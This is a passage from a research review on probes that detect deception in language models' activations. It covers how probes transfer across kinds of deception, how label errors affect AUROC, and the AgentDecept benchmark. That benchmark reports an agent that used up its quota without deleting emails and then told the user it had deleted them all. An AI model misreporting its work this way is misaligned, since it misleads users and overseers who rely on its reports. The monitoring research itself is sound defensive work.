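Selecting components by their descriptions is therefore better evidence that different kinds of deception share something, because it used no test labels. Two of the components that the language model rated highly contrast denying or deflecting with giving specific details, and another reflects hedging and defensive wording. Many lies have these features, but honest people also deny things, a caveat included in the language model's ratings. A probe on these components may detect a defensive way of answering that often accompanies deception.

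The unselected probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while the replication's probe scored 0.157 with the same model and pair of tasks. Yoo and Skapars read layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had found best for transfer, while the replication read a layer at 27.5% of the depth. The layer may therefore matter more for transfer than the Gemma test suggests, but the two studies also differed in how many honest and deceptive examples they used.

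### False reports by agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task puts the agent under pressure, such as a limit on how often it can query a service. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota without deleting any emails, then told the user that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and labelled explicit false claims as falsification. These labels don't depend on a prompt that asks for a lie.

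Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained probes on its activations. On real transcripts from Gemini agents, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 transcripts with a false claim (18.9%). It caught 21 (56.8%) when the threshold flagged 2%, and all 37 when it flagged 5%.

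In the two-Gaussian model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 would catch about 71% of positive cases at a 1% false positive rate. The measured catch rate is much lower, possibly because a few honest turns have unusually high scores. The probe scores a transcript by its highest-scoring token, so one odd token can raise the whole transcript's score. With only 37 positive cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 10% to 34%.

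This result measures detection within one kind of deception, because the probe was both trained and tested on falsification. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment and for evasive wording, partly on synthetic dialogues, and combined the three. But 37 of the 39 deceptive transcripts in the combined test were falsifications, so the test provides almost no evidence about detecting the other two kinds.

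The probe also read GLM's activations, while Gemini wrote the false reports. It may therefore detect that a report contradicts earlier tool output, which GLM can detect from the transcript. This could help monitor agents whose activations are unavailable, but a language model can make the same comparison by reading the transcript.

### Different kinds of deception, different correlates or wrong labels

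A probe trained on one kind of deception may transfer poorly to another because models represent the two kinds differently, because each dataset has its own surface features that correlate with deception, or because many labels are wrong.

We can calculate the effect of wrong labels. Suppose a share a of the responses labeled deceptive are honest, a share b of those labeled honest are deceptive, and the mislabeled responses score like others of their true class. Then

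measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Errors of this kind move the AUROC toward 0.5, but they can't lower a good probe's AUROC below 0.5 unless a and b add up to more than 1. They therefore probably don't explain scores like 0.147.

Wrong labels may explain much of why probes scored lower on the harm-pressure questions with wrong choices. The check by Cooney and colleagues contradicted the labels of 34% of supposed lies and 13% of honest answers. If all those labels were wrong, a perfect probe would score 0.77. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on Mistral's answers to such questions, and these scored 0.75 and 0.82, while matched probes on the other three sets scored at least 0.94.

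On the trained liars, a and b would have to add up to 0.39 for wrong labels to explain the fall in the response probe's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. That seems like a lot, given that the researchers had removed every response whose reasoning didn't show the belief.

Surface features that correlate with deception explain the reversals more naturally. A probe that has learned tone or length will score honest responses as more deceptive than lies wherever the honest responses have more of that feature. A probe that tracks the answer a task expects can reverse in the same way, as happened in Jayabahu's game. This explanation also fits the probes on five small models that all misranked the same sandbagging text, because the models were not being deceptive themselves.

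The follow-up probe's results also fit the idea that the probe partly detects traces of an instruction to deceive. The prompted and the trained gender models deny the same knowledge in answer to the same questions, but only the prompted model has an instruction to do so in its context, so such a probe should do worse on the trained models. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model represents the lie, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

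More varied training instructions have not reliably reduced the problem. When Cooney and colleagues trained the response probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instruction pairs, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

There is less direct evidence that models represent several kinds of deception differently, because the datasets that contain different kinds also differ in prompts, topics and format. Researchers could remove these other differences by having one model invent a false detail in some responses and leave out an important fact in others, with the same topics and format throughout. They would also need honest responses to the same prompts for comparison. If a probe trained on the inventions failed to detect the omissions, but a probe trained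 on the omissions detected them, the model would probably represent the two differently. If the first probe detected both, correlates of deception would be the likelier reason for the failures in the existing matrices.
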